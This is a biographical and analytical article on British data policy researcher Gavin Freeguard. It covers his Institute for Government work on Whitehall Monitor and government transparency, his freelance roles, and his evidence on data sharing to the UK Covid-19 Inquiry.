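# Gavin Freeguard: from the Institute for Government to freelance data policy work

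## His career in outline

Gavin Freeguard is a British researcher and adviser who works on how government collects, uses, shares and publishes data. From 2013 to 2020 he worked at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, where he led its work on data and digital government. Since then he has been a freelance consultant. He is also an associate of the Institute, working with it on particular projects without being on its full-time staff. He has degrees in history and political thought, and before joining the Institute he helped run a prize for political writing and advised a senior Labour politician.

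Freeguard came to artificial intelligence through his work on data. A department that wants software to sort benefit claims or summarise case files needs records that it can find, understand and lawfully share. People outside the department need a way to learn that the system exists and how well it performs. Freeguard had worked on both problems for years, mostly with spreadsheets and spending returns, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The older articles on the Open Data Institute's *Gavin Freeguard* page map data in the UK government, while the newer ones cover large language models (the systems behind chatbots), generative AI in education and the government's "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI.

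### Four terms

Open data is data that anyone may use, share and build on. Freeguard (2018), in *Gaps in government data*, gave the example of transport apps, which use GPS positions from buses to predict when the next one will arrive. But his main argument for good government data was that it helps departments tell whether their policies are working and improve them, and that publishing it allows Parliament, the media and the public to hold them to account.

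Transparency data is information government publishes about itself, such as spending, staff numbers and organisation charts. Departments are supposed to publish their spending over £25,000, but the Institute for Government reported in a press release for its *Whitehall Monitor 2018* (2018) that more than a fifth of such spending from 2017 was still unpublished.

Freedom of information (FOI) is the legal right to request information that a public body holds, whereas the government itself chooses what to publish as transparency data. A public body can refuse a request on grounds set out in law, and according to the same press release, the government withheld information in over half of all requests in the previous year. Freeguard has written about FOI several times. The Institute for Government's *Gavin Freeguard* page includes a piece on how three new departments, including the one for leaving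 the European Union, were answering requests. He also wrote in Prospect magazine about why departments had become less willing to release information.

Digital government is the use of technology and data to run public services and departments. It includes the online forms citizens fill in and the systems behind them, which may be decades old. The Institute for Government's *Making a success of digital government*, which appears among Freeguard's work there, estimated that better use of technology could save up to £2 billion by 2020.

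### Education and first jobs

Freeguard graduated from Oxford in 2007 with a degree in modern history and politics. In 2012 he completed a master's in the history of political thought and intellectual history at University College London and Queen Mary, University of London. The years come from an entry on him in The Orwell Foundation's *Governance*, written when he was new to the Institute for Government.

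His first job, from 2007 to 2012, was at the Media Standards Trust, which the Institute for Government's longest profile of him describes as a media policy "think-and-do-tank". Part of his job was running the Orwell Prize for political writing, first as administrator and then as deputy director. The Orwell Foundation gives his other title at the Trust as senior researcher, but most later profiles give it as senior editor. He may well have held one title and then the other.

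The Orwell Prize was small when Freeguard started there in 2007, the year Jean Seaton became its director. Bernard Crick, George Orwell's first biographer, had devoted his royalties to it, and it was first awarded in 1994. The Orwell Foundation's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) credits Seaton with adding new prizes and a programme of events, with support from the Media Standards Trust among others. Freeguard and Seaton came up with the Orwell Youth Prize, a writing competition for secondary school pupils. It became a registered charity in April 2014, and he was one of its trustees.

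After leaving the Trust in 2012, he became political adviser on culture, media and sport to Harriet Harman, then Labour's shadow secretary of state for that brief. According to the Institute, he also advised the Labour shadow Cabinet. He cannot have held the job for long, since he joined the Institute in 2013. His profiles list no other party political post.

### Seven years at the Institute for Government

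The Institute for Government is a registered charity that aims to make government more effective. It has cross-party governance, and its main funder is the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, one of the Sainsbury family's charitable trusts. It publishes research and commentary and holds public events, aimed particularly at senior politicians and civil servants. It focuses on whether departments can hire, plan, spend and measure properly, whichever party runs them.

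Freeguard's main task at the Institute was Whitehall Monitor, its yearly data-based report on UK central government. When he discussed the 2015 edition in a Friday Lunchtime Lecture, *Using open data to chart government*, the organisers noted that he had also worked on transparency in government contracting and on preparing politicians for office. He also edited a daily email on data visualisation, *Warning: Graphic Content*, in his own name.

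His titles changed as he rose. The old Orwell Foundation entry lists him as a "researcher", and by the 2015 talk he was a senior researcher. The Institute's press release of 25 January 2018 names him as associate director and author of that year's Whitehall Monitor. On 30 September, the news site Global Government Forum called him head of data and transparency in *Think tank urges UK to improve data transparency* (2018). "Associate director" sounds like a grade and "head of data and transparency" like a subject area, so he could have held both titles at once. Prospect's *Gavin Freeguard* page still gives the second title. One of his three articles there is about ministers resigning from Theresa May's government, which ended in July 2019, so the title fits the same period.

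The Institute describes Freeguard as "latterly" programme director, and the Open Data Institute gives the fuller title of programme director for data and digital government. No dated page shows when he was promoted, but it must have been between autumn 2018 and his departure in 2020.

### Freelance work since 2020

Freeguard left his full-time staff job at the Institute and became an associate there. Neither his public profiles nor the Institute's account gives a reason for the change. As an associate, he continued to run Data Bites, a series of short talks on public sector data projects, and worked on the Institute's study of how public bodies shared data during the pandemic. He also wrote an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

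In February 2021 he joined the policy team of the Open Data Institute (ODI) as a special adviser. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in London in 2012. The non-profit company advises governments and businesses on publishing, sharing and managing data, and argues for policies that would make this easier. Despite its name, much of its work concerns data that cannot be fully open, such as health records. From November 2022 Freeguard looked after the policy team while the ODI searched for a new head of policy, whom it expected to appoint in spring 2023.

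By then he was also an associate of Connected by Data, a campaign group that Jeni Tennison, a former chief executive of the ODI, set up in 2022. It wants communities to have a say in whether and how governments and companies use data and AI that affect them, an approach usually called public participation. The Institute for Government, by contrast, usually writes for ministers and officials. Freeguard is the group's policy associate and writes its news round-up, Data Policy Digest. MyData's *Gavin Freeguard* page for a June 2023 conference described him as helping to coordinate civil society groups on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the then government's proposal to change UK data protection law.

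Sorting his present posts from his past ones takes some care, because profiles often stay online after the jobs they list have ended. The Institute's long profile looks recent because it mentions the move of Data Bites to the consultancy Public Digital, which held its first event in the series on 6 November 2024 (Public Digital, 2024). But it also refers to "Harriet Harman KC MP", a description that was correct only between September 2022, when Queen's Counsel became King's Counsel, and 2024, when she left the House of Commons. Someone at the Institute seems to have updated the sentence on Data Bites and left the rest as it was. That sentence is now out of date too, since the Institute for Government's *Data Bites* page lists the host as Think Digital, in partnership with State of the Future.

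The long profile and the ODI's text of late 2022 both list Freeguard as a trustee of The Orwell Foundation, but he is not on the Foundation's own list of board members for 2023–24. Its annual report for the year to August 2025 does not include him among the trustees who stepped down during that year, which suggests that he had left before it began. He is also not one of the ten trustees on the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ORWELL FOUNDATION* page, in a copy from March 2026. The charity's own list and the official register are better evidence than a biography on somebody else's website, so he should be described as a former trustee. His seat on the Youth Prize board is also a former role, since the Charity Commission's *THE ORWELL FOUNDATION* entry records that the Youth Prize's funds passed to the Foundation on 1 April 2021.

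For the other posts, the best recent evidence is PublicTechnology's *Gavin Freeguard* page, which the publisher prepared for an event on 21 May 2024. OpenUK's *Gavin Freeguard* and a mySociety profile are undated, but both call Harman "KC", so they date from September 2022 or later. The mySociety profile omits Connected by Data, which probably means little, since short biographies often leave things out. The firmest recent fact is that the Institute for Government's *Gavin Freeguard* page still listed him as an associate in May 2026.

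| Organisation | His role | Latest dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Government | Associate | Current in May 2026 | Institute for Government |
| Open Data Institute | Special adviser, from February 2021 | Current in May 2024 | PublicTechnology |
| Connected by Data | Policy associate | Current in May 2024 | PublicTechnology |
| Public Digital network | Member | Current in May 2024 | PublicTechnology |
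| HM Treasury's User and Preparers Advisory Group, on government financial reporting | Member | Current in late 2022 | Open Data Institute |
| UK Open Government Network | Steering group member | Current in late 2022 | Open Data Institute |
| Office for Statistics Regulation | Adviser | Past by late 2022 | Open Data Institute |
| Administrative Data Research UK | Adviser | Past by late 2022 | Open Data Institute |
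| Orwell Foundation | Trustee | Past by 2023–24 | The Orwell Foundation |
| Orwell Youth Prize | Trustee | Held in 2015, now past | Friday Lunchtime Lectures |
| mySociety, Ada Lovelace Institute, Full Fact | Consultant | Client by late 2022, named again in May 2024 | PublicTechnology |
| Royal Statistical Society | Consultant | Client by late 2022 | Open Data Institute |
| Alan Turing Institute, Understanding Patient Data | Consultant | Client by the time of the long profile, last updated in or after late 2024 | Institute for Government |

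Most of his consultancy clients work on subjects close to those of his salaried jobs. mySociety is a charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where anyone can send an FOI request. Full Fact checks public claims, often against official statistics. Understanding Patient Data, which began at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, explains to the public how the health service and researchers use patients' records. Two other clients work mainly on AI: the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. His profiles name his clients but don't describe the work he did for them.

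## Charting government at the Institute for Government

When Freeguard joined the Institute for Government in August 2013, his new colleagues had just spent a year going through more than 500 pieces of Whitehall data, including budgets, accounts and staff numbers, to find out how effectively departments were performing. They concluded in Public Finance's *The Whitehall data deficit* (2013) that nobody outside government could tell, because too little of the data it published was usable. Freeguard's work on Whitehall Monitor addressed the same question.

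### Turning published figures into an assessment

Freeguard's team collected figures that departments, the Office for National Statistics and others had already released, put them into Excel and drew charts. The team called this "essentially data journalism" in the Institute for Government's *Charting government*, and said it had made 225 charts, at around nine an hour, while ministers moved in and out of office.

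*Whitehall Monitor 2015* (Freeguard, Andrews and colleagues, 2015) covered the full term of the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition, from 2010 to 2015, in 163 charts. It separated inputs (money and staff), outputs (what departments did with them, such as passing laws and answering letters) and outcomes (what changed in the country as a result).

The team looked for a benchmark for staff counts, preferably a target the government had set itself, because a count means little on its own. The civil service shrank by 15%, from nearly 480,000 full-time equivalent staff at the 2010 Spending Review to just over 406,000 in March 2015, but the government had expected to have about 380,000 by then.

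The team devised its own measures where no official ones existed. Departments' spending plans nearly always change during the year, so the researchers checked whether each department had explained the changes and whether a member of the public could easily find the explanation. A low ranking was evidence that a department explained its finances badly, not that it managed them badly. The Treasury, which reports on changes to other departments' plans, came joint last with HM Revenue and Customs, having also come last the year before. Treasury officials "seemed unconcerned" when the team contacted them and offered no explanation.

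The charts were weakest on outcomes. The coalition had given each department "impact indicators", such as reoffending rates or the proportion of trains running on time. In seven departments, fewer than half of the indicators moved in the right direction. But half the indicators at the education and international development departments lacked data, and many departments had never said whether they wanted a number to rise or fall. Five years of open data had let outsiders describe the machinery of government in some detail, but Freeguard and colleagues concluded that it was still extremely difficult to work out what impact departments had had.

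Some basic staff records were poor too. Departments listed about one in eight civil servants under an "unknown" or "other" profession, and their figures often did not match their own published organisation charts. The team suspected that officials could not be using data this bad, but acknowledged that departments might have better, unpublished versions.

Paul Maltby, the official who had led the government's open data programme, largely agreed. In *Institute for Government Whitehall Monitor report*, Maltby (2015) called the assessment fair and thought it better presented than many internal reports for senior leaders. He accepted that published data was poor because government made too little use of it, and admitted that his programme had been "too much of a layer on top of existing government practice". He disagreed with the hint that the government's commitment was fading, and disputed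 the claim that it had gone from four open data advisory groups to none, since a new steering group had already met.

Meg Hillier, who chaired the House of Commons public accounts committee, also welcomed the report and told departments to "up their game", according to Civil Service World's *Government must not get complacent on open data progress, says IfG* (2015). Several departments asked to copy the team's analysis of civil service grades so that they could examine how they had structured their own teams.

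### The 2018 edition

Freeguard and four colleagues wrote the fifth edition, published in January 2018. Its 94 charts drew on over 500 datasets, and its eight chapters covered topics from political leadership to measuring performance. Since the 2015 edition, the country had voted to leave the European Union, and Theresa May had become prime minister and then lost her majority in the June 2017 election.

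Its main finding was about turnover among ministers. The Institute for Government counted 85 of 122 ministers who were new in post since the election. The Ministry of Justice, which was facing a crisis in prisons, had had six secretaries of state since 2010. The Department for Work and Pensions had had five since 2015, while it was introducing Universal Credit, a large and difficult benefits reform. Under the coalition, by contrast, six secretaries of state had stayed in the same job for the full five years.

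The Institute argued that this turnover was slowing preparations for Brexit. The government had introduced only five of the nine bills it needed, and about 1,000 pieces of secondary legislation (detailed rules made under existing Acts) could take up more than 100 days of parliamentary time. But turnover can't be the whole explanation, because a government without a majority would have struggled to pass contentious bills even with experienced ministers. The Institute also listed the prime minister's weakened authority among the causes.

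In *Better data for a better Brexit*, an article about the 2017 edition, Freeguard put the civil service at around 385,000 staff in September 2016, its smallest size since the Second World War. The 2018 edition showed that numbers had begun to rise again, with 8,000 additional staff since June 2016. It also found that a third of the government's major projects worth over £1 billion were at risk of running late or over budget.

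In 2015, Freeguard and his colleagues had described the UK as a recognised world leader in transparency with problems to fix. The Institute now said that government was becoming less transparent. Part of its evidence was the unpublished spending from 2017, estimated at over a fifth of all spending above £25,000.

That figure is probably a share of the files that should have appeared rather than of the money spent, since nobody outside government can add up payments that departments haven't disclosed. Departments publish this spending monthly, so a researcher can list the expected files and look for each one. The figure also depends on the cut-off date, because a department that publishes about a month in arrears would not normally have released its December file by 25 January, when the report came out.

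Such a check of later releases would show that the Department for Exiting the European Union published *Spend over £25,000, July 2018* (2018) on 30 August and *Spend over £25,000, October 2018* (2018) on 29 November, while the Department for International Trade didn't publish *Spending over £25,000, October 2018* (2018) until 11 December. The trade department then added missing data about one of its groups in June 2021, so a file can count as published and still be incomplete.

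The Sunday Times made a broader count, which also covered gifts, travel and meetings, and found 92 of 202 promised publications late or missing, according to Civil Service World's *Whitehall fails to publish nearly half of documents included in transparency pledge*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that departments treated publication dates as optional.

### Five things government should publish

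In September 2018 Freeguard turned from late files to data that government did not collect, did not publish or published in a form few people could follow. *Gaps in government data* called for a list of every department's datasets, clearer spending figures, more data on how public services perform, and better data on outsourcing and the public sector workforce.

Freeguard wanted spending figures to be meaningful to the public. Anyone trying to find out what government spent on mental health had to piece it together from budget lines with names like "NHS Providers net expenditure". Categories also changed with ministers' priorities, which made it hard to compare one year with the next. The environment department's accounts for 2014–15, for example, had a line for supporting a green economy that had disappeared a year later.

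Some of the missing numbers on public services were basic. There had been no routine national figures on GP consultations since 2008. Officials said much police time went on incidents that weren't crimes, such as those involving mental health, but the data did not show these incidents. Central government also lacked data on the quality of the 80% of local authority roads that did not yet need maintenance. Freeguard admitted that this might look highly technical, but he wanted the figures as an early warning, because a council short of money can look after its busiest roads while the rest slowly get worse.

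The workforce data had similar gaps. Staff were leaving the Brexit department at a rate of 9% a quarter, while the whole civil service lost 9% over a year. But departments defined turnover differently and kept poor records of people moving between jobs inside the civil service. Only the Fast Stream, the scheme for recruiting future leaders, published any data on social background.

Freeguard put the list of datasets first. He told Global Government Forum that it would help departments understand how they used the data they already had, make that data easier to find and reveal any other gaps. This order seems right, because a full list would let other people look for gaps without repeating years of work. Freeguard and his colleagues had found many of the other gaps by trying to use the data and failing. The list would also require little new data collection. However, a department could publish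 a complete list without improving the datasets on it or changing anything else.

### Outsourcing and freedom of information

The gap in outsourcing data involved the most money. Government spent £277 billion on goods, works and services from outside suppliers in 2016/17. Freeguard wanted the government to link its records of tenders, contracts and payments so that people could follow a purchase from request to bill. That would require a list of all public sector contracts and a list of suppliers, each with a unique identifier such as a company number. The government had already promised the list of suppliers in its anti-corruption strategy of December 2017.

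His best example was Carillion, a large contractor that collapsed in January 2018. The Cabinet Office had a workable list of the company's contracts with central government, but officials had to ask Carillion about its contracts with the rest of the public sector. The government itself lacked data it urgently needed to work out which services might stop.

The transparency rules for services that the state ran directly also didn't cover private contractors. Labour's 2017 manifesto proposed extending FOI to them, as the Information Commissioner and the Institute had suggested. Freeguard (2017), in *How open data can address Whitehall's challenges in the next five years*, thought the idea worth taking seriously but had reservations. It wasn't clear whether the contractor or the department should handle requests. He also doubted that answering requests one at a time would make government better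 at managing its contracts. For that he preferred publication from the start, either through clauses in the contracts or through the Open Contracting Data Standard, a common format for contract data.

The 2015 edition of Whitehall Monitor called freedom of information (FOI) a "useful backstop", because the public had no general legal right to data and departments could otherwise decline to publish it. Freeguard and his co-authors were therefore worried when responsibility for FOI policy moved to the Cabinet Office, which had a record of withholding information.

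### Does openness help government?

In the same 2017 article, Freeguard tried to persuade ministers that transparency would help them as well as the public, calling it "a tool, not a toil". They were a difficult audience, as the Home Office under May had been the slowest department at answering FOI requests, and the share of requests in which it withheld information had risen from 25% in 2010 to 40% in 2016.

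One of his examples was May's plan for social care, which critics called the "dementia tax". A small circle of advisers put it into the Conservative manifesto without consultation, and May had to retreat during the campaign. Another was Brexit, where the EU had published its negotiating mandate and set the agenda for the talks, while May's government had promised "no running commentary". Freeguard cited Institute research suggesting that openness could strengthen negotiators by reducing their room for manoeuvre, presumably because the other side gains less by pushing someone who has publicly ruled out a concession.

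The social care example is the more convincing of the two, because consultation might well have exposed the plan's problems before voters did. The EU was open, but it was also the much larger party, so its control of the agenda may have had little to do with publishing documents.

John Manzoni, then chief executive of the civil service, argued against openness about single departmental plans, which set out each department's priorities. The government published short versions of the plans but not the full ones. Manzoni said in Civil Service World's *IfG calls for transparency after Manzoni hints at secret single departmental plans* that the full plans might include projected job losses, and that having to plan in public "changes the dynamic of a conversation". This resembles the common worry that officials will write less down if they expect outsiders to read it.

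Two of Freeguard's colleagues, Martin Wheatley and Tom McGee, replied that the published versions didn't show how departments divided their money between objectives, so nobody could judge what they had achieved. This is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't address Manzoni's point about frankness. The fuller private plans also weaken the suspicion in the 2015 report that officials had nothing better to work with than the poor data they published. Freeguard partly answers Manzoni with his point about negotiators, accepting that publicity limits what people can do but saying the limits can be useful. His argument works better for trade talks than for a discussion of redundancies.

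Another common objection is that people will misread the data. The 2015 edition recommended publishing notes with every dataset and having government explain what the most important results meant. It argued that publishing even badly presented data was better than withholding it.

### Missing numbers in children's services

In July 2020, near the end of his time on the Institute's staff, Freeguard applied these ideas to children's centres and youth services in England. He and Colm Britchfield wrote *Missing Numbers in Children’s Services* (2020) in partnership with Nesta, an innovation foundation, drawing on existing research, a workshop and interviews.

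Council spending on Sure Start children's centres, which offered help to families with young children, fell by 62% in real terms between 2009/10 and 2017/18. Many of these services were easy to cut because the law did not require councils to provide them and the lack of data made their benefits hard to prove.

Like Whitehall Monitor, the report looked at inputs, outputs and outcomes, but it added need, meaning how many children could benefit from a service. Need was especially hard to measure because official records mostly covered children already in contact with services. One interviewee said of the main national dataset on children in need that "there are no children in these data". Even a list of children's centres was hard to find. Health, education and justice services kept separate records, and there was usually no reliable way to link records about the same child.

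Greater Manchester's analysts made better use of existing data on whether children were ready for school by breaking it down by ward, which let them compare 215 areas instead of 10. They could then identify areas where children were doing well despite high deprivation, and others where children were doing worse than their circumstances would suggest.

The drawbacks of transparency looked more serious here than they had in Whitehall. Some councils saw the returns they sent to central government as a box-ticking burden, because they involved a lot of work and brought little useful back. Some also feared being blamed for failing services if they opened up their data. Families had reasons to worry too, including that information about their immigration status might reach the Home Office. Freeguard and Britchfield suggested looking for compulsory returns that government could scrap, using anonymised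 data for research, and discussing the use of personal data openly with the public.

One interviewee called talk of better data a "comfort blanket" that distracted people from deeper problems. The authors partly agreed, because responsibility for these services was split between central government, councils and charities. No one was in charge overall, and a better dataset would not change that.

They proposed starting with two government departments and one council working together for 12 to 24 months. The partners would find out what data people needed and what already existed, then compare the two before paying for improvements. As part of this, they would publish a list of the data they held, much as Freeguard had asked every department to do in 2018.

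National progress had been slow. Freeguard had hoped that *Gaps in government data* would influence the National Data Strategy, which the government announced in June 2018, but by July 2020 Brexit and other political events had delayed the strategy. The government had also not appointed the chief data officer it promised in 2017. In 2015 Freeguard's team had asked for a definitive register of government organisations, so that datasets would at least be consistent about what belonged to each department. The Government Digital Service had since begun building such registers, but that work had stalled.

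## Freelance work on how the state uses data

National plans had stalled, but individual teams in government were still doing useful work with data, often without colleagues elsewhere knowing. The Institute for Government started the Data Bites series in April 2019 to give these teams an audience, and Freeguard kept running it after he left the staff.

### Data Bites and the Open Data Institute

Each Data Bites event has four eight-minute presentations, each followed by eight minutes of questions, because there are eight bits in a byte. The Institute for Government wanted the events to document projects, bring together people who worked with data in different professions, and show everyone else what better data could do. It held 49 events, the last in March 2024.

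Public Digital hosted the 50th that November. The organisers give speakers a standard set of questions, including what difference their project will make to citizens and how they will know whether it has succeeded. Philip Nye and Finn Baker, for example, who presented the Institute's database of all government ministers since 1979, planned to judge it partly by how many people used it and whether journalists and academics cited it. The series is better at spreading ideas than at testing them, because speakers describe their own projects.

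Data Bites has since moved again, to Think Digital in partnership with State of the Future. The Institute for Government directs enquiries about the series to Freeguard, so he apparently still helps run it.

As a special adviser at the Open Data Institute (ODI), Freeguard wrote about data policy across government. The ODI credits him with a report, *Mapping data in the UK government*, and with articles under the same title on capability, innovation, equity, ethics and engagement. The last three subjects concern the people the data is about, who had featured little in Whitehall Monitor. He also worked on a report about data literacy in government and on the ODI's policy manifesto.

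### Sharing data in the pandemic

As an associate of the Institute for Government, Freeguard co-wrote two reports on what happens to data that several public bodies need. *Doing data justice*, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, is about the justice system before, during and after court hearings. A case passes through many organisations, which makes it hard to track. Freeguard had met a similar problem with children's records in his work with Nesta.

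The other report was about the pandemic. The Institute held six private roundtables in the summer of 2022, in partnership with the software consultancy Scott Logic. Freeguard and Shepley (2023), in *Data sharing during coronavirus*, combined these discussions with interviews and desk research. One roundtable was about the law, and the others covered:

- the service that got food and medicine to clinically extremely vulnerable people
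- efforts to prevent fraud, including in Covid support schemes for businesses
- the exchange of figures on infections and vaccinations between national, devolved and local government
- a scheme to collect GP records for planning and research
- the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, which brought together data from across the health service.

Freeguard and Shepley concluded that the law had not been the main obstacle to data sharing, although the government was planning to loosen data protection law partly to make sharing easier. One participant said the Digital Economy Act 2017, which gives public bodies powers to share data for certain purposes, had cut the time needed to reach an agreement from between six and 30 months to about four weeks at the fastest. The bigger problems were officials who didn't know what the law allowed, senior people who understood little about data, and departments that were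 unwilling to share.

The roundtables may have made the law look easier than it was, since many participants had worked on projects that succeeded in sharing data. Health data also needed Control of Patient Information (COPI) notices from the health secretary, which let organisations share confidential patient information for a limited time to deal with Covid. Freeguard and Shepley reasonably treated the notices as part of existing law because they were issued under existing regulations, but officials can't count on such a notice in ordinary times.

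The experience of local directors of public health better supports the authors' view. They waited for patient-level data even after a COPI notice had allowed organisations to share it. When it arrived, they could use their local knowledge to trace outbreaks to particular workplaces. National officials had designed new systems such as NHS Test and Trace without planning how councils would get the results.

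The service for vulnerable people worked better because its team knew exactly what the data was for. Supermarkets needed names and addresses to deliver food, but nobody running the service needed to know which illness made a person eligible, so the team could leave that out. Its leaders were also more confident in refusing requests to use the data for other things because the purpose was clear.

Officials consulted too little on the GP records scheme, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and had to pause it in 2021 after a public outcry. The share of patients in England refusing to let their records be used beyond their own care rose from 2.7% to 5.4%, leaving about 1.5 million fewer patients' records available for research.

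Many participants nevertheless assumed that more sharing was a good thing. Freeguard and Shepley disagreed, arguing that there were good reasons for "some friction" in sharing personal data. They cited a poll by the National Data Guardian, the watchdog for health and care data, in which 70% of people wanted the rules to return to their pre-pandemic form.

They therefore asked ministers to keep the requirements for written assessments of the risks of using personal data and for data protection officers, both of which the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have removed. They also wanted the Bill to strengthen public engagement, possibly by making it compulsory for public sector data-sharing projects. For officials, they proposed a playbook of templates and guidance, a single contact point in central government for councils seeking data, and a sharing framework agreed in advance.

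The model for the framework was the Wales Accord on the Sharing of Personal Information, which had helped the Welsh government respond to Covid. The accord took many years of meetings to agree, so England would have to start long before the next emergency. Computer Weekly's *Institute for Government cautions government to draw right lessons from pandemic* focused on the authors' warning against learning the wrong lessons from Covid.

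### The expert report for the Covid-19 Inquiry

Later in 2023 Freeguard gave evidence on the same subject to the second module of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which examined how political leaders and officials took their main decisions. His expert report, *Political and administrative decision making in relation to the Covid-19 pandemic* (Freeguard, 2023), covered the role of data. The report was dated 26 September, and the Inquiry published it on 10 October, the day he gave oral evidence.

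The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had asked Freeguard to identify the main sources of data and judge whether decision-makers had adequate access to them, how well the data showed the effects on vulnerable groups, and whether different parts of government shared enough of it. According to the Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 10 October 2023* (2023), he wrote the report of about 70 pages from public material and his own knowledge, before the Inquiry had gathered most of its evidence. He saw some of that evidence later. His expertise was in Westminster and Whitehall, so he largely left out Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

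He began with about 30 reports since the mid-1990s on how government could use data better, and found that their authors kept making the same recommendations. Four kinds of barrier came up again and again:

- **Technical:** departments recorded similar things in different ways, or kept them on computer systems that were decades old.
- **Legal:** many different laws allowed sharing, but officials were often unsure which one applied.
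- **Cultural and organisational:** staff feared sharing something they shouldn't, and the department that paid for a dataset might not be the one that benefited.
- **Political:** ministers changed often and had other priorities, such as Brexit.

As an example of the political barrier, Freeguard said ministers had still not permanently filled the post of government chief data officer. The Treasury had appointed its own chief data officer only in 2022. After hearing about the plans, Hallett asked, "So we have roadmaps, we have strategies; any action?" Freeguard said there was some, and pointed to the Cabinet Office helping departments assess how ready they were to do more with data.

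Early in the pandemic, some of the most important data did not exist. Ministers stopped community testing on 12 March 2020, after which officials could no longer see how far the virus had spread. Freeguard quoted a modeller who compared hospital admissions and deaths to the tip of an iceberg. Andrew O'Connor, counsel to the Inquiry, said that a couple of weeks after community testing stopped, there had been about 6,000 positive tests, while later estimates put the number of people infected at close to half a million.

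Even the data that did exist reached Downing Street by email, spreadsheet and phone, and people copied figures from scraps of paper onto whiteboards. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, at one point compiled its list of patients from individual emails. Freeguard told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that these flows should have been largely automatic.

Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic in 2016, had given officials a warning. Participants were unclear about how they would get epidemiological information, and the exercise produced a recommendation for a cross-government group to sort this out. Freeguard found no sign that anyone had acted on it. The exercise also started in week seven of the epidemic, so nobody practised setting up the data in the early weeks.

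O'Connor then showed him a briefing for the prime minister and Cabinet from 18 March 2020, a few days before the first lockdown. It gave the number of people infected as 5,000 to 10,000 on one page and 30,000 to 40,000 on the next. It had full figures for how quickly the NHS 111 phone line answered calls, but none for how many intensive care beds were occupied. Freeguard blamed copying and pasting without proper checks. The briefing, which came from the Inquiry's own evidence, fits closely with what he had pieced together from public sources.

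About a week later, officials had a prototype dashboard that included the missing figures on intensive care. Freeguard understood that Downing Street had brought in data scientists, and thought private companies might have supplied software. The team gradually automated much of the work, and a public version let anyone explore the figures. Officials and modellers also found less obvious sources of data, including virus traces in sewage, location data from Google phones and school attendance. Freeguard called the dashboard one of the government's successes, but agreed with O'Connor that officials could have built it before the pandemic.

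O'Connor suggested that the COPI notices had in effect opened up health data, as the Digital Economy Act had done for other data. Freeguard replied that data protection law was already flexible enough. He thought the notices mattered mainly as a signal, and officials had described them to him as "a badge of honour and a security blanket". The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had also reassured officials by promising in March 2020 to be pragmatic.

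Local government had a harder time, as it had in his work with Shepley. Freeguard described someone who was asked to share data with a local resilience forum and was willing to, but didn't know what one was. He accepted that councils varied widely in their ability to handle data, but said even the most experienced felt they weren't getting what they needed. The government had also set up Test and Trace outside local public health teams, which already knew how to trace infections.

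Data on ethnicity improved slowly. Public Health England published two reports in 2020 on why Covid was affecting some groups worse than others, and both concluded that there was too little data. By the second wave, later that year, the weekly Covid-19 surveillance report included more figures on disparities. From May 2021 the agency also published a separate dataset on these disparities, which did not cover underlying health conditions.

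One suggestion was to require death certificates to record ethnicity. Ian Diamond, who led the Office for National Statistics, had told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that morning that this would introduce errors, because the person best able to state their ethnicity has died. He preferred to take the information from NHS records, but Freeguard's report cited evidence that the ethnicity data in those records was poor. Diamond's method is probably better in the long run, but only once the NHS has improved its recording.

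Freeguard also worried that the progress made during the pandemic was being lost. He cited Matt Keeling, an epidemiologist who modelled the spread of Covid. Keeling had written in September 2022 that getting data was even harder during the monkeypox outbreak, because only people affiliated with the UK Health Security Agency could see it, and only on an agency laptop.

His recommendations at the hearing were fairly modest. Government should first find out why some of those 30 reports had led to change and others had not. It should appoint data leaders with real power, teach senior officials enough to ask good questions, and think about data whenever it designs a policy or service. He knew that most of this was familiar, but his first proposal might help keep the others from being ignored.

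Freeguard had wanted a chief data officer, and Craig Suckling held the post by November 2024, when he spoke at the 50th Data Bites. Public Digital reported that Suckling wanted to tackle culture, incentives, skills, technology, trust and coordination. These overlap heavily with the barriers Freeguard had described a year earlier, so filling the post had not removed them.

### Responses to his evidence

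The press focused on the chaos. openDemocracy's *Early Covid pandemic saw Number 10 sharing data on ‘scraps of paper’* took its headline from Freeguard's evidence. It also quoted an email that O'Connor had read out, in which the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings complained about inconsistent NHS numbers.

The most detailed criticism came in December 2023 from medConfidential, which campaigns to keep patients' records confidential. Its *note on Gavin’s Terms of Reference and Evidence to UK Covid19 Inquiry* called him an "undisputed clear expert" on government data but argued that the Inquiry also needed someone who knew the NHS.

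Its first complaint was that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had paid too little attention to the chief medical officer's rank. He is also a permanent secretary, the top grade in the civil service, and the group thought he should therefore be able to instruct the rest of government as well as the NHS. This is its weakest point, because rank alone would not let one permanent secretary give orders to another's department. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, had told the Inquiry on the same day as Freeguard that permanent secretaries report to the cabinet secretary, whose job includes getting departments to work together.

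medConfidential was on firmer ground about the National Clinical Data Repository, an older NHS England system that it regarded as the forerunner of the Covid-19 Data Store. The group said his written evidence left it out. It didn't come up in his oral evidence either, and Freeguard and Shepley had described the Data Store without mentioning it. Without that history, a reader could easily think that the Data Store's problems began with Covid.

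The group said the repository's secrecy had carried over into the Data Store. Freeguard and Shepley were less critical, noting that the NHS had been open about the private companies involved and had received awkward headlines as a result. Both could be right, because patients can know who the contractors are and still know little about who is using their records or why.

The two sides disagreed less about the COPI notices than the note suggests. The group stressed that the notices only broadened the effect of existing regulations for a time, and Freeguard had also played down how much new permission they gave.

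The main disagreement was over what to keep ready for the next emergency. Freeguard and Shepley thought preparation would probably mean keeping systems such as the Data Store running. medConfidential replied that officials would find other uses for a permanent pool of health data and lose the public's trust, as they had with GP records. It pointed out that the technology company Palantir had set up its tools for the NHS quickly in March 2020, and said government could have tools set up just as quickly again.

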